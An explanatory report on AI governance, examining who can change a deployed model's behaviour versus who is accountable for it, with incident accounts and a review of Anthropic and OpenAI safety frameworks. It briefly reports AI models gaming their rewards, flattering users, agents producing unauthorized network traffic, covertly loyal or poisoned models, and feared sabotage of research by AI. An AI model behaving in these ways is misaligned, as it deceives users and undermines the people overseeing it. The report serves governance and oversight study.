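# When the people accountable for an AI system are not the people who control it

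## What it means to be accountable for an AI system and to control it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems name an executive, a safety board or a committee of directors to approve what those systems may do. Other people, most of them engineers, can change how a system behaves after its public release. Suppose an executive approves a model for release in February, after weeks of testing. In April an engineer adds one line to the written instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and its answers change for millions of people. The executive is still named as the approver but never reviewed the new behavior.

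Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, went through a mild version of this in 2026. On April 16 it added an instruction to the prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, that limited final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more. The instruction was released with a new model, Opus 4.7, but it also applied to two older models in the tool, including Opus 4.6, which had been there since February. The company was already investigating complaints about quality. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a wider set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus models, and the company removed the instruction on April 20. The account describes no rule-breaking. Staff had tested the wording for several weeks and had seen no harm in the evaluations they ran.

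### The parts of a running system

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the structure that computes with them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes a weight as the strength of a connection between two of the model's processing nodes. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs.

The chatbots and coding tools people use are AI systems, each made up of a model and the components around it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how laws, standards and academic papers use the two terms and found the boundary between them very unclear. It proposed that the model consists of the weights and architecture, while the other components, including the interface that handles inputs and outputs, belong to the system. This distinction can determine who is blamed. When a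 Chinese court convicted the developers of the application AlienChat of producing obscene material, it blamed the system's developers rather than the underlying model because the system's own components had drawn out the behavior.

A system prompt is text that the operator, the company running the service, places before a user's messages to instruct the model. It is not part of the weights, so the operator can change it without any training. Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts* explains that the company's apps start every conversation with such a prompt, which the company updates periodically. Those updates do not apply to the API, the channel through which other companies' software calls the model, so two people can use the same weights on the same day under different instructions. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for its current models, but some chats use unpublished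 versions.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, which changes its weights. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. Staff first train the model on examples of ideal responses. Then the model answers prompts, a set of reward signals rates the answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Between May 2024 and the end of April 2025, OpenAI released five major updates of this sort to GPT-4o without changing the model's name.

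A deployment push puts new code, settings or a new model into live service. Some pushes take much longer than others. One of those GPT-4o updates, finished on April 25, 2025, made the model flatter its users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI softened the behavior by editing the system prompt late on Sunday night, but restoring the earlier model, which it began on Monday, took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users that month, and OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default personality could not suit them all.

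A change route is a way to alter a running system's behavior, such as a prompt edit, fine-tune, code push or configuration switch. Anthropic's trouble in spring 2026 involved three of these routes, none of which changed the model's weights. Besides the prompt line, the company had lowered a default setting for how long the model reasons and shipped code with a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning.

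### Accountability

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organization, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Because people use "accountability" for almost any good quality of an institution, Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough that an observer could check whether accountability was present. He was writing about European public bodies, but the definition also fits companies fairly well. The actor might be the executive who approved a release, and the forum a board of directors, a regulator or a court.

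Scholars have disputed whether the last element, consequences, belongs in the definition. Bovens kept it, arguing that the possibility of a sanction, even if never used, separates being held to account from volunteering information. By that standard, a blog post explaining a failure is transparency, and it becomes part of accountability when a particular body can question its writers and act on the answers. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) apply the same point to AI laboratories. They want a named person on every consequential decision, but call the name "decoration" if the record can change nothing.

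Large organizations make it hard to pick the actor. A policy crosses many desks, and some of the people who shaped it have left by the time it fails. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes several ways around it. A forum can hold the whole organization to account. It can go to the person at the top, who answers for everyone below. Or it can judge individuals by what each actually contributed, which is fairer and much more work. (He also considers holding any member liable for the whole, and thinks it suits only small collegiate bodies.)

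Courts often take the first option and hold the company responsible, leaving it to sort out its own staff. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discounted fare, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and a tribunal rejected the argument. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the case that an institution answers for any standard its system states, and must therefore specify who may set and revise those standards. The second point matters as much as the first, because even after liability settles who pays, someone in the company still has to be able to find the faulty instruction and remove it.

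### Authority on paper and control in practice

Sign-off authority is the documented right to approve or refuse a model, a release or a change. Effective control is the practical ability to change how a running system behaves, or to stop it. A policy document can grant sign-off authority, but it cannot create effective control merely by assigning it, because that control depends on permissions, tools and timing.

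Definitions of control in the AI literature differ on whether they include people and their accountability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines control in technical terms, without reference to people, as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed so that it behaves as desired. Rosenbacke and colleagues define it as the capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt the action while there is still time, "with accountability for failing to exercise that capacity." Their definition suits their purpose of describing control that works. It is less useful for describing control that has gone wrong, because an engineer who can rewrite a prompt unnoticed, and who answers to nobody for it, would not count as having control. Effective control in the narrower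 sense leaves accountability out, so that one can ask whether the people who control a system are also accountable for it.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) lists authority, access, tooling and time as separate requirements for real control. An engineer may have permission to cancel a deployment but lack access to the records that would show it needs cancelling. A rollback command may exist, but an irreversible action may go through before anyone has time to decide whether to use it. Jarmak also reports that she built a queue to hold certain actions of her own AI agents for a human decision, but an audit found that missing components let scripts bypass it. While the gap remained, whoever was supposed to approve those actions had sign-off authority but no way to enforce a refusal.

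Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turn this into a rule of proportion, taken from earlier work on human-machine systems. Responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

The signs rank things that have no unit of measurement, so the rule can be used to check a design but not to calculate anything. One of their examples is a manager who has the final say over whom to hire but signs off on an AI system's recommendations without assessing the candidates. The manager has full authority but lacks the ability to exercise it, so under the rule the manager has too much responsibility for the position.

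Any of the three can exist without the other two. An on-call engineer may have the access needed to change a live prompt, but no right to approve the change and no forum to answer to for it. A review committee may have the right to refuse a release, even though its members answer to no one for their votes and the release software does not require their approval. A chief executive may have to explain to a legislature a prompt she never saw, under a policy that gives someone else the right to approve prompts.

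The chief executive's position may be reasonable. Bovens describes the British model of ministerial responsibility, in which the minister takes the blame before parliament for the whole department. This gives the minister a strong reason to find out what the department is doing. But the model relies on the minister then holding officials to account, which is impossible if nobody can tell which official did what. The person who made the change should not necessarily take all the blame either. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which discusses automated research, rejects the idea that the scientist who presses the final button is responsible for all that the system does. It argues that responsibility should depend on control over the action, knowledge of the risk, capacity to prevent harm and formally assigned duties. An engineer who edits a prompt on a manager's instruction, and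 cannot test the result, has a lot of control over the action but falls short on most of the other criteria.

### Three directions of divergence

Divergence occurs when the person documented as accountable for an AI system lacks effective control of it, or when the person with effective control is not documented as accountable. It can arise in three ways.

- **From below.** An engineer edits a chatbot's system prompt at night, and the executive who approved the release learns of it from the news. The 2025 edits to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, are the public example.
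- **From above.** A safety board withholds its approval, and the chief executive ships the model anyway.
- **From another company.** A hospital names its medical director as accountable for a patient chatbot, and the supplier that hosts the model replaces it with a new version over a weekend.

An override from above does not always separate accountability from control, because a chief executive usually outranks a safety board and may be entitled to overrule it. If the company's documents give the executive the final decision, and the executive answers for it, then the same person has both accountability and control, even if the decision is unwise. The two diverge when the board's approval is required on paper but the release goes ahead without it, or when the board must still explain a release it tried to stop.

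When the people accountable for an AI system and the people who control it work for the same company, a forum can always fall back on holding the whole organization to account. That fallback is weaker in the supplier case, where the organization that answers to the patient cannot change the model's weights and the supplier, which can, has never dealt with the patient.

### Delegation, and four questions to ask of a change

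Executives need not approve every edit. A company that changes its prompts weekly cannot convene its board each time, and handing this work to others is ordinary delegation. Bovens observes that in a democracy, voters empower representatives, who empower ministers, who empower officials, and each is accountable to whoever empowered them. Delegation differs from divergence in that the approver knows what they have delegated and can take it back.

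Rosenbacke and colleagues offer the power of attorney as a model. The person who grants it names in writing who will act and within what limits, and can revoke it later. For a prompt, this might mean that a product team may change tone and length but not safety instructions, and keeps a log that the approving executive can read. The executive does not need to know about each edit, only which kinds of edit the team may make. This delegation can decay without anyone deciding to end it, as the team's permissions grow, people stop using the log, or the executive who set the limits moves to another job. Economists describe a related gap between formal and real authority.

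Four questions show, for any given change, which side of the line it falls on.

| Question | Where the answer lies | Anthropic's prompt line of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could make it? | Edit rights, credentials, release tools | The company writes "we" and gives no role |
| Who had to approve it? | Written policy, enforced review settings | Several weeks of tests, but no named approver |
| Who knew of it? | Logs, notices, change records | The staff who tested and shipped it; no mention of notice to users |
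| Who could reverse it? | Rollback rights and tools, and time to use them | The company, which did so four days after shipping |

If someone could make a change without the required approval, and the approver did not know, the divergence came from below. If the approver refused and the change went ahead, it came from above. If nobody in the accountable organization could have made or reversed the change, another company holds the control. In the Anthropic case, public information is too limited to establish or rule out a divergence, though the company has since promised tighter controls on prompt changes, as well as tools that make those changes easier to review and audit.

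The third and fourth questions, about knowledge and reversal, can have partial answers. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in May 2026 OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorized network traffic from AI agents under evaluation, but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. Similarly, an operator can restore yesterday's prompt in minutes but cannot withdraw the advice that people acted on in the meantime.

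Jarmak's audit, the closest published method to this test, checks what each role named as accountable can authorize, alter, stop or reverse. She wants these powers tested with the role's actual permissions, not with an administrator's account in a demonstration. If there is a gap between a role's accountability and its control, she allows either giving the role the control it lacks or moving the responsibility to whoever already has that control. Jarmak acknowledges that the support for this is thin. It rests on one conceptual paper, by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, and on interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance features. This evidence provides no estimate of how often such gaps occur in software companies.

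## The ways a running model's behaviour can be changed

A company that wants to know who can change its model first has to list everything that affects the model's output. ISACA, a professional association for information systems auditors, advises keeping an inventory that records who can change each model and who can roll it back. For this purpose, it counts the weights, prompts, search indexes, fine-tuning data and surrounding code as part of the model. Companies rarely publish which employees hold these rights, so outsiders have to infer much of this information from incident reports.

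### System prompts

The staff who build a product can usually edit its system prompt. An edit takes effect once it reaches the servers and can be reversed by restoring the old text, so it is a convenient emergency fix. Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) still includes an October 2024 plan under which staff could reword the prompt if they had no immediate solution for a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safety limits.

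Developers have tended to test prompt edits less thoroughly than new weights. After the trouble with its word-limit instruction, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, and to keep removing lines to see what each one does. If the company keeps old versions, an edit is easy to trace, since anyone can compare two texts.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

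Changing the weights takes longer and involves more people. In reinforcement learning, the reward-driven stage of fine-tuning, the model's behaviour depends on which signals staff choose and how much each one counts. Someone who adds a signal can change how the model talks without writing an instruction about it.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Months later, staff noticed that Nerdy, a personality users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The reward signal for that personality had favoured answers with goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. Training applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but the word also spread to answers without that prompt, probably in part because OpenAI reused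 the model's own outputs as training examples.

Removing the signal did not fix GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt of Codex, its programming tool, and published a command for users who wanted to delete that instruction. Mentions of goblins are easy to count, and staff might have taken much longer to notice a less distinctive habit.

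Anthropic has reported more serious training faults involving reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks and scoring rules from which a model learns. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February 2026 after the model began to game its rewards. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic also found that misconfigurations had caused some runs to train on the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because it could teach models to hide what they are doing.

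In April the developer froze changes to its production training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in training. People who write practice tasks or dismiss warnings about them therefore influence a model's behavior, although they work several steps away from the executive who approves the finished model.

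New weights get the widest testing of any change. OpenAI tests candidate models for ChatGPT with automated evaluations, hands-on trials by experts, safety tests and a comparison on a small number of users. In 2025, though, the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered misuse by malicious users, and staff used the tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress.

### Safety classifiers and filters

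Safety classifiers are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and can stop the main model from responding. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model as two products with different safeguards. Anyone could use the first, Claude Fable 5. When its classifiers linked a request to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or attempts to copy the model's abilities, the request went to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards in the second product, Claude Mythos 5, which was for approved cyberdefenders. It also planned a third arrangement for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

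Customers using the same weights can get different behaviour depending on their access status. Staff who run the safeguards can also adjust a classifier's sensitivity, or retrain it on newly discovered attacks, without changing the main model. Each adjustment changes what users can get from a model that has already passed its release review. Anthropic said it had tuned Fable's classifiers to be overcautious and hoped to narrow them after launch. Safeguards can also vary inside the company. In August 2026, Anthropic was building controls to prevent its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

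### Retrieval, memory and the code around the model

Ordinary software assembles the text a model receives. Retrieval code searches a collection of documents and inserts relevant passages, memory code adds notes from earlier conversations, and other code trims what no longer fits. Someone who updates a company's help pages may change its chatbot's answers without knowing that the chatbot reads them. Engineers can have the same effect by changing code that runs before the model, and xAI blamed such a change for Grok's offensive posts in July 2025.

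The bug that made Claude Code forgetful in spring 2026 was in code of this type. Engineers meant the code to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, but it kept clearing it at every later turn. According to Anthropic, the change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by the company's own staff. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug 15 days after its release, on April 10.

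### Routing and configuration switches

A router decides which model answers a request. ChatGPT's router for GPT-5 chose among several variants, some built for speed and others for longer reasoning (Fortune, 2025). It failed for part of the day on August 7, 2025, during the launch. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. In the same statement, he announced changes to how the router chose a model and promised to make it clearer which model was answering. Without knowing that, a user might easily have mistaken a routing fault for a bad model.

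Configuration switches set defaults and limits. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. The company told users about the change and let them switch back, but most kept the new default. Anthropic restored high effort on April 7, after complaints. Reversing the change was technically easy, and the five-week delay came from deciding whether to do it.

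### Serving infrastructure: the Claude bugs of 2025

Bugs in serving infrastructure, the hardware and software that run a model's calculations and carry requests to it, can change how the model behaves. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), Anthropic's account, describes three such bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, although nobody had decided to change Claude's behaviour.

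Starting on August 5, the first bug sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a forthcoming, much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, increased the misdirected traffic. It peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Some misrouted requests may not have produced worse answers.

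On August 25 a misconfiguration appeared on servers using TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (the word fragments a model produces one at a time) that should have been very rare, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers. The problem affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

The remaining bug began on August 25 or 26, when new code for choosing the next token triggered a hidden fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Parts of the calculation ran at different numerical precision and produced different results for which token was most probable, and sometimes the best candidate was dropped altogether. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the effect on Haiku 3.5 and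 some Sonnet 4 requests to August 26 through September 5, and later adds Opus 3 to the affected models.

Anthropic's evaluations missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a few bad tokens might not lower a test score. The company also wasn't continuously testing quality on the live systems, where the misrouting occurred. Privacy controls prevented engineers from reading most of the conversations users were complaining about, and the symptoms differed between hardware platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quoted a more basic criticism from commenter Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests (small automatic checks on individual pieces of code).

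In this episode, engineers decided to rebalance traffic and to improve token selection. Neither was a decision about how Claude should answer, so a rule requiring approval for changes to the model's behavior would probably not have covered them.

### The routes compared

No survey has measured access rights or speeds across AI companies, so the table generalizes from these incidents and from ordinary software practice. The access column is the least certain.

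| Route | Who can usually change it | Time to take effect | Reversal | Usual tests | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Product staff | Minutes to hours | Restore the old text | Selected evaluations | Version history, if kept |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Researchers; writers of tasks and rewards | Days to months | Restore old weights (about a day for GPT-4o); habits can persist in later models | Evaluations, expert trials, safety tests, user comparisons | New weights and training logs; causes hard to find |
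| Classifiers and filters | Safeguards staff | Minutes for a setting, longer for retraining | Restore the old setting or classifier | Simulated attacks, false-alarm rates | Settings and logs; sometimes a notice to users |
| Retrieval, memory and context code | Software engineers; document owners | Minutes to hours after release | Restore the code; stored notes may remain | Code review and software tests | Good for code, often poor for documents |
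| Routing | Platform engineers | Minutes | Quick, once someone notices | Software tests | Server logs; users may see nothing |
| Configuration switch | Product or operations staff | Minutes | Switch back | Varies from none to full evaluations | Settings history |
| Serving infrastructure | Infrastructure engineers; chip and compiler suppliers | Hours to days | Roll back, after finding the cause | Software tests and benchmarks | Deployment logs, with no obvious link to behavior |

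The quickest ways to change a running model's behaviour tend to have the narrowest tests, because fully evaluating every settings change would take away the speed that makes settings useful in an emergency.

### Why small changes combine

Testing each change well would not be enough, because two changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*. An AI agent follows a rule that lets members of an authorized group use the bank accounts in its memory. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds an account to the memory. Each is safe alone, the first because the memory contains no account and the second because Bob is not in the group, but together they give Bob access to the account.

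To find out whether this happens in practice, the researchers used established automated methods to generate updates to an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools. They tested pairs of updates by running the agent with neither update, with each one alone and with both. They kept only the pairs for which the first three runs were safe and neither update alone made the agent less useful. On a set of banking tasks, 22 of the 157 remaining pairs (14%) failed when combined. On a much broader set, 19 of 1,243 failed (about 1.5%), and on a third set, 2 of 11 did. The researchers also found 18 cases in which three updates failed together although every pair of them was safe. These results show that updates can clash without any attacker, but they cannot predict how often a company's own edits will clash, because the rates varied widely and only one model was tested.

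Checking every combination in advance soon becomes impractical. If an agent has *n* versions each of its memory, prompts and tools, the number of ways to combine versions from at least two of the three is

3*n*² + *n*³

Ten versions of each make 1,300 combinations, and one new prompt adds 120. Zhang and colleagues propose checking only the combinations that arise during a task, just before the agent acts. In their tests, at most 1.27% of cases still failed, and 20% to 34% of actions needed checks. The method relies on supervision during operation for combinations that advance approval cannot cover.

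*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves with a small example that combining safe parts does not guarantee a safe whole. In the example, a forbidden capability requires two others at once. If two agents each have a different one of these, neither can reach the forbidden capability alone, but together they can. A proof cannot show how often the parts of real systems combine this way.

Commercial systems have had similar trouble. Anthropic said its word-limit instruction did damage "in combination with other prompt changes," and OpenAI suspects that several changes that each looked promising, including a new reward signal, together made GPT-4o flatter its users. In August 2025 the load-balancing change multiplied an existing routing error twentyfold. In December 2024 Anthropic had added a workaround for a bug that sometimes dropped tokens. Engineers removed it in August 2025, believing they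 had fixed the cause, and exposed the deeper compiler fault that the workaround had been hiding.

One change can also hide the effect of another. While Anthropic was looking for the bug that discarded Claude Code's reasoning, an unrelated change to how the tool displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. As a result, staff missed it even when they tested the public version.

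If one manager approves a line in the prompt and another approves a memory update, each after a test that found no problems, neither has approved the system that people will use. To approve that system, someone would have to test the whole configuration as it will run, and repeat the test after each change.

### Copying a model and altering it

Security work on AI has concentrated on preventing theft. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes confidentiality, which a thief breaches by copying the weights, from integrity, which means that nobody has modified the system secretly or without authorization. The research organization RAND has published a framework of threats and defenses for confidentiality, but Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for integrity.

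Anthropic's security plan of October 2024 had a similar emphasis. It required more than one person to authorize access to the weights, to reduce the risk of theft, and it included fake weights as bait for intruders. Other measures in the plan, such as mandatory code review and the security team's review of infrastructure changes, also protect against tampering. But a security reviewer looks for vulnerabilities, and might see nothing wrong with a load-balancing change that makes the model's answers worse.

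California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased model weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. The requirement does not cover prompts, filters, routing, or the weights of models already released.

Insiders make a model's integrity especially hard to protect. Banerjee and Aarne point out that junior researchers work directly with training data and weights, while senior executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. Crude tampering with weights is fairly easy to detect, because deleted weights show up as zeros, and adding random noise makes the model measurably worse than its saved copies. Poisoned training data is much harder to detect. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers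 can already train openly available models to covertly serve one party's interests, in ways that output tests fail to reveal.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend using checksums to detect when an attacker swaps one set of weights for another. A checksum is a short code computed from the weights that changes if the weights do. It would not have detected the faults behind Anthropic's trouble in 2025, which lay outside the weights, and it would not detect a new system prompt. Their definition of integrity concerns secret or unauthorized changes, so it does not cover an edit that a product team makes openly and with permission, even if the executive accountable for the model never hears of it.

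## What AI companies' documents say about who approves what

Whether an executive must hear of a product team's prompt edit depends on the company's own rules. The most detailed rules that companies publish are in frontier safety frameworks, policies on how a developer assesses severe risks and who decides whether to proceed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have one, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.)

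Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks are fairly clear about who approves a new model, but much vaguer about who approves a prompt edit, a fine-tune or a filter change months later. The clause that comes closest to requiring approval for all three is in a list of security practices at the back of an OpenAI document.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023 and issued five new versions between February and July 2026. Under the latest, version 3.4 (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. In-house experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the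 plans that depend on it may go ahead. The policy has no rule for what happens if the two disagree.

The officer also approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts, makes sure the policy has enough resources, proposes amendments, receives reports of violations and decides what the text means. One person therefore applies the rules, interprets them and hears complaints about violations. Anthropic partly offsets this by letting staff take a complaint, anonymously if they wish, to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the people who can receive it must include a board member. The policy does not guarantee the same for a complaint about the chief executive.

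Anthropic's board of directors usually learns of a decision after it is made, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who choose some of the directors and have no financial stake in the company. Both receive the decision, the Risk Report and the internal criticism of it. They must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on an argument about marginal risk, namely that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

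This makes the board's role depend on which argument the executives make. They need the board's approval to proceed with a very capable model if they concede that it is dangerous but no worse than its rivals, but not if they conclude that it is safe in absolute terms. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund suggested requiring board approval for any model above a certain level of capability. They thought this would have little downside and make the company meaningfully more accountable.

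Anthropic promises to investigate every report of a violation and to update the board on these reports each quarter, whether or not they proved correct. It also promises to tell the board promptly about any confirmed violation that poses a material safety risk. In March 2026 the company published a revised reporting policy that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. That should help when an engineer suspects that a change needed approval but does not want to accuse anyone.

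### Outside review at Anthropic

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewers do not judge whether the decisions were right. As of late May 2026, Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy included no result from such a review.

The log includes a self-assessment from October 2024. Anthropic had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy specified. The company judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk, and it dealt with the missed deadline partly by lengthening the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The lapses were small, and Anthropic volunteered them. But it also decided for itself how much they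 mattered and then relaxed the rule it had broken. Outside review is supposed to improve on this sort of arrangement.

Outside experts can also review the substance of a Risk Report. Anthropic must arrange this only if the report covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Williams and Freund criticized these conditions as narrow and wrote that the company would in effect be "grading its own homework." In April 2026, after their analysis appeared, Anthropic gave the Trust the right to request such a review at any time and to approve the reviewers.

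### What Anthropic requires after a release

Anthropic's policy does not mention system prompts. The closest it comes to a rule on later changes is a commitment about the safeguards described in a Risk Report. The company will either keep to that description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations," generally in the next report. It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk. Nobody has to approve a change beforehand, and the staff who make it have to judge whether it is noteworthy.

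A report describes Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. If staff loosen a filter just after the date the first report covers, about seven months could pass before the change appears in a report.

Anthropic has committed to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons, including its classifiers, at least as strong as they are now. Staff may change the details, and the company will describe the updates in its Risk Reports. An engineer who weakened those classifiers would break this commitment, but the policy doesn't assign anyone to check the change before it goes live.

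Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a fine-tuned model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. Otherwise, the Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve the release if it counts as a "relevant" deployment decision. The policy doesn't define "relevant", so the officer decides whether the release counts.

An older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 2.2 (2025), had a trigger that did take prompts into account. The company had to consider a full reassessment once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated, and a footnote counted better prompting among those improvements. Anthropic measured them by elapsed time because it had no way to estimate their combined effect. Version 3.4 no longer has this trigger. The regular Risk Reports partly replace it, since they come at least as often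 and cover every public model, but the policy no longer requires anyone to consider the combined effect of six months of small changes.

### The insiders left out of a security standard

Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, 2025, also changed how Anthropic treated the risk from its own employees. The policy's ASL-3 Security Standard sets out protections against theft of model weights. The new version excluded "sophisticated" insiders and any insider compromised by a state from the threats that the standard had to withstand. Previously, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised.

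The footnote defines "sophisticated" by access rather than skill. The term covers anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. That presumably includes many of the people who train and run the models.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. For chemical and biological weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft of the model's weights. Only a few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the total risk. For automated AI research, the company was mainly worried about AI systems sabotaging its work from within, which does not require theft either.

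This is a reasonable argument about theft, but some of the people with that access could also tamper with a model. After the amendment, meeting this standard was no evidence of protection against the employees with the most access, though the amendment left Anthropic's other controls on staff, such as code review, in place.

In version 3.4, Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate research, all developers guard against unauthorized changes to models and restrict what employees can do, "up to and including the company's CEO." Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard unilaterally. Its own plans for that stage include keeping central logs of all critical development work and using AI to search them for worrying behavior by insiders. These logs would make it much easier to establish who changed a model and who knew about it.

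### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates the people who advise from those who decide. A panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and safeguards for each release the framework covers and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can also accept any remaining risk.

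The advisers have little power to resist the company's leadership, which appoints them for one-year terms, picks their chair and can make a decision without them. The framework states that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster.'" A chief executive who released a model against the group's advice would be following the rules, so this would not be a divergence.

In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its board's Safety and Security Committee had "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved." The framework, which followed in April, is less specific about delay. It allows the committee to see how the process works, request reports and review decisions, and it allows the board to reverse those decisions. But it does not require the leadership to notify the committee before each release, so the board might reverse a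 decision only after the public had started using the model.

Any employee can report a suspected violation, and OpenAI promises to investigate and to correct confirmed ones. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not commit in its framework to updating the board regularly about these reports. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisers' recommendation, with limits on sensitive information. This helps employees who already suspect a problem more than those who don't know there is anything to ask about.

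A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, responds to California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible in the EU, and refers readers to the older framework for how deployment decisions work. In Bovens's terms, OpenAI has chosen to hold the whole organization to account. A regulator would know which company to fine, but would need internal records to find out who made a particular decision. Neither document mentions the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review models before release.

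The newer framework does list job titles for those who may propose changes to it, including the general counsel, the chief information security officer and the Head of Preparedness. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says that the *Financial Times* later reported, in August, that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and that OpenAI responded that the team still existed. Outsiders cannot settle this from the framework, because its text would be the same whether or not the team existed.

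OpenAI's practice has also changed faster than its main framework. In April 2025, the company expected to update the framework before any model reached "Critical," its highest level of dangerous capability. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed a broader approach than the current framework, which it promised to revise. Two weeks later, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the Astra model had reached Critical for cybersecurity.

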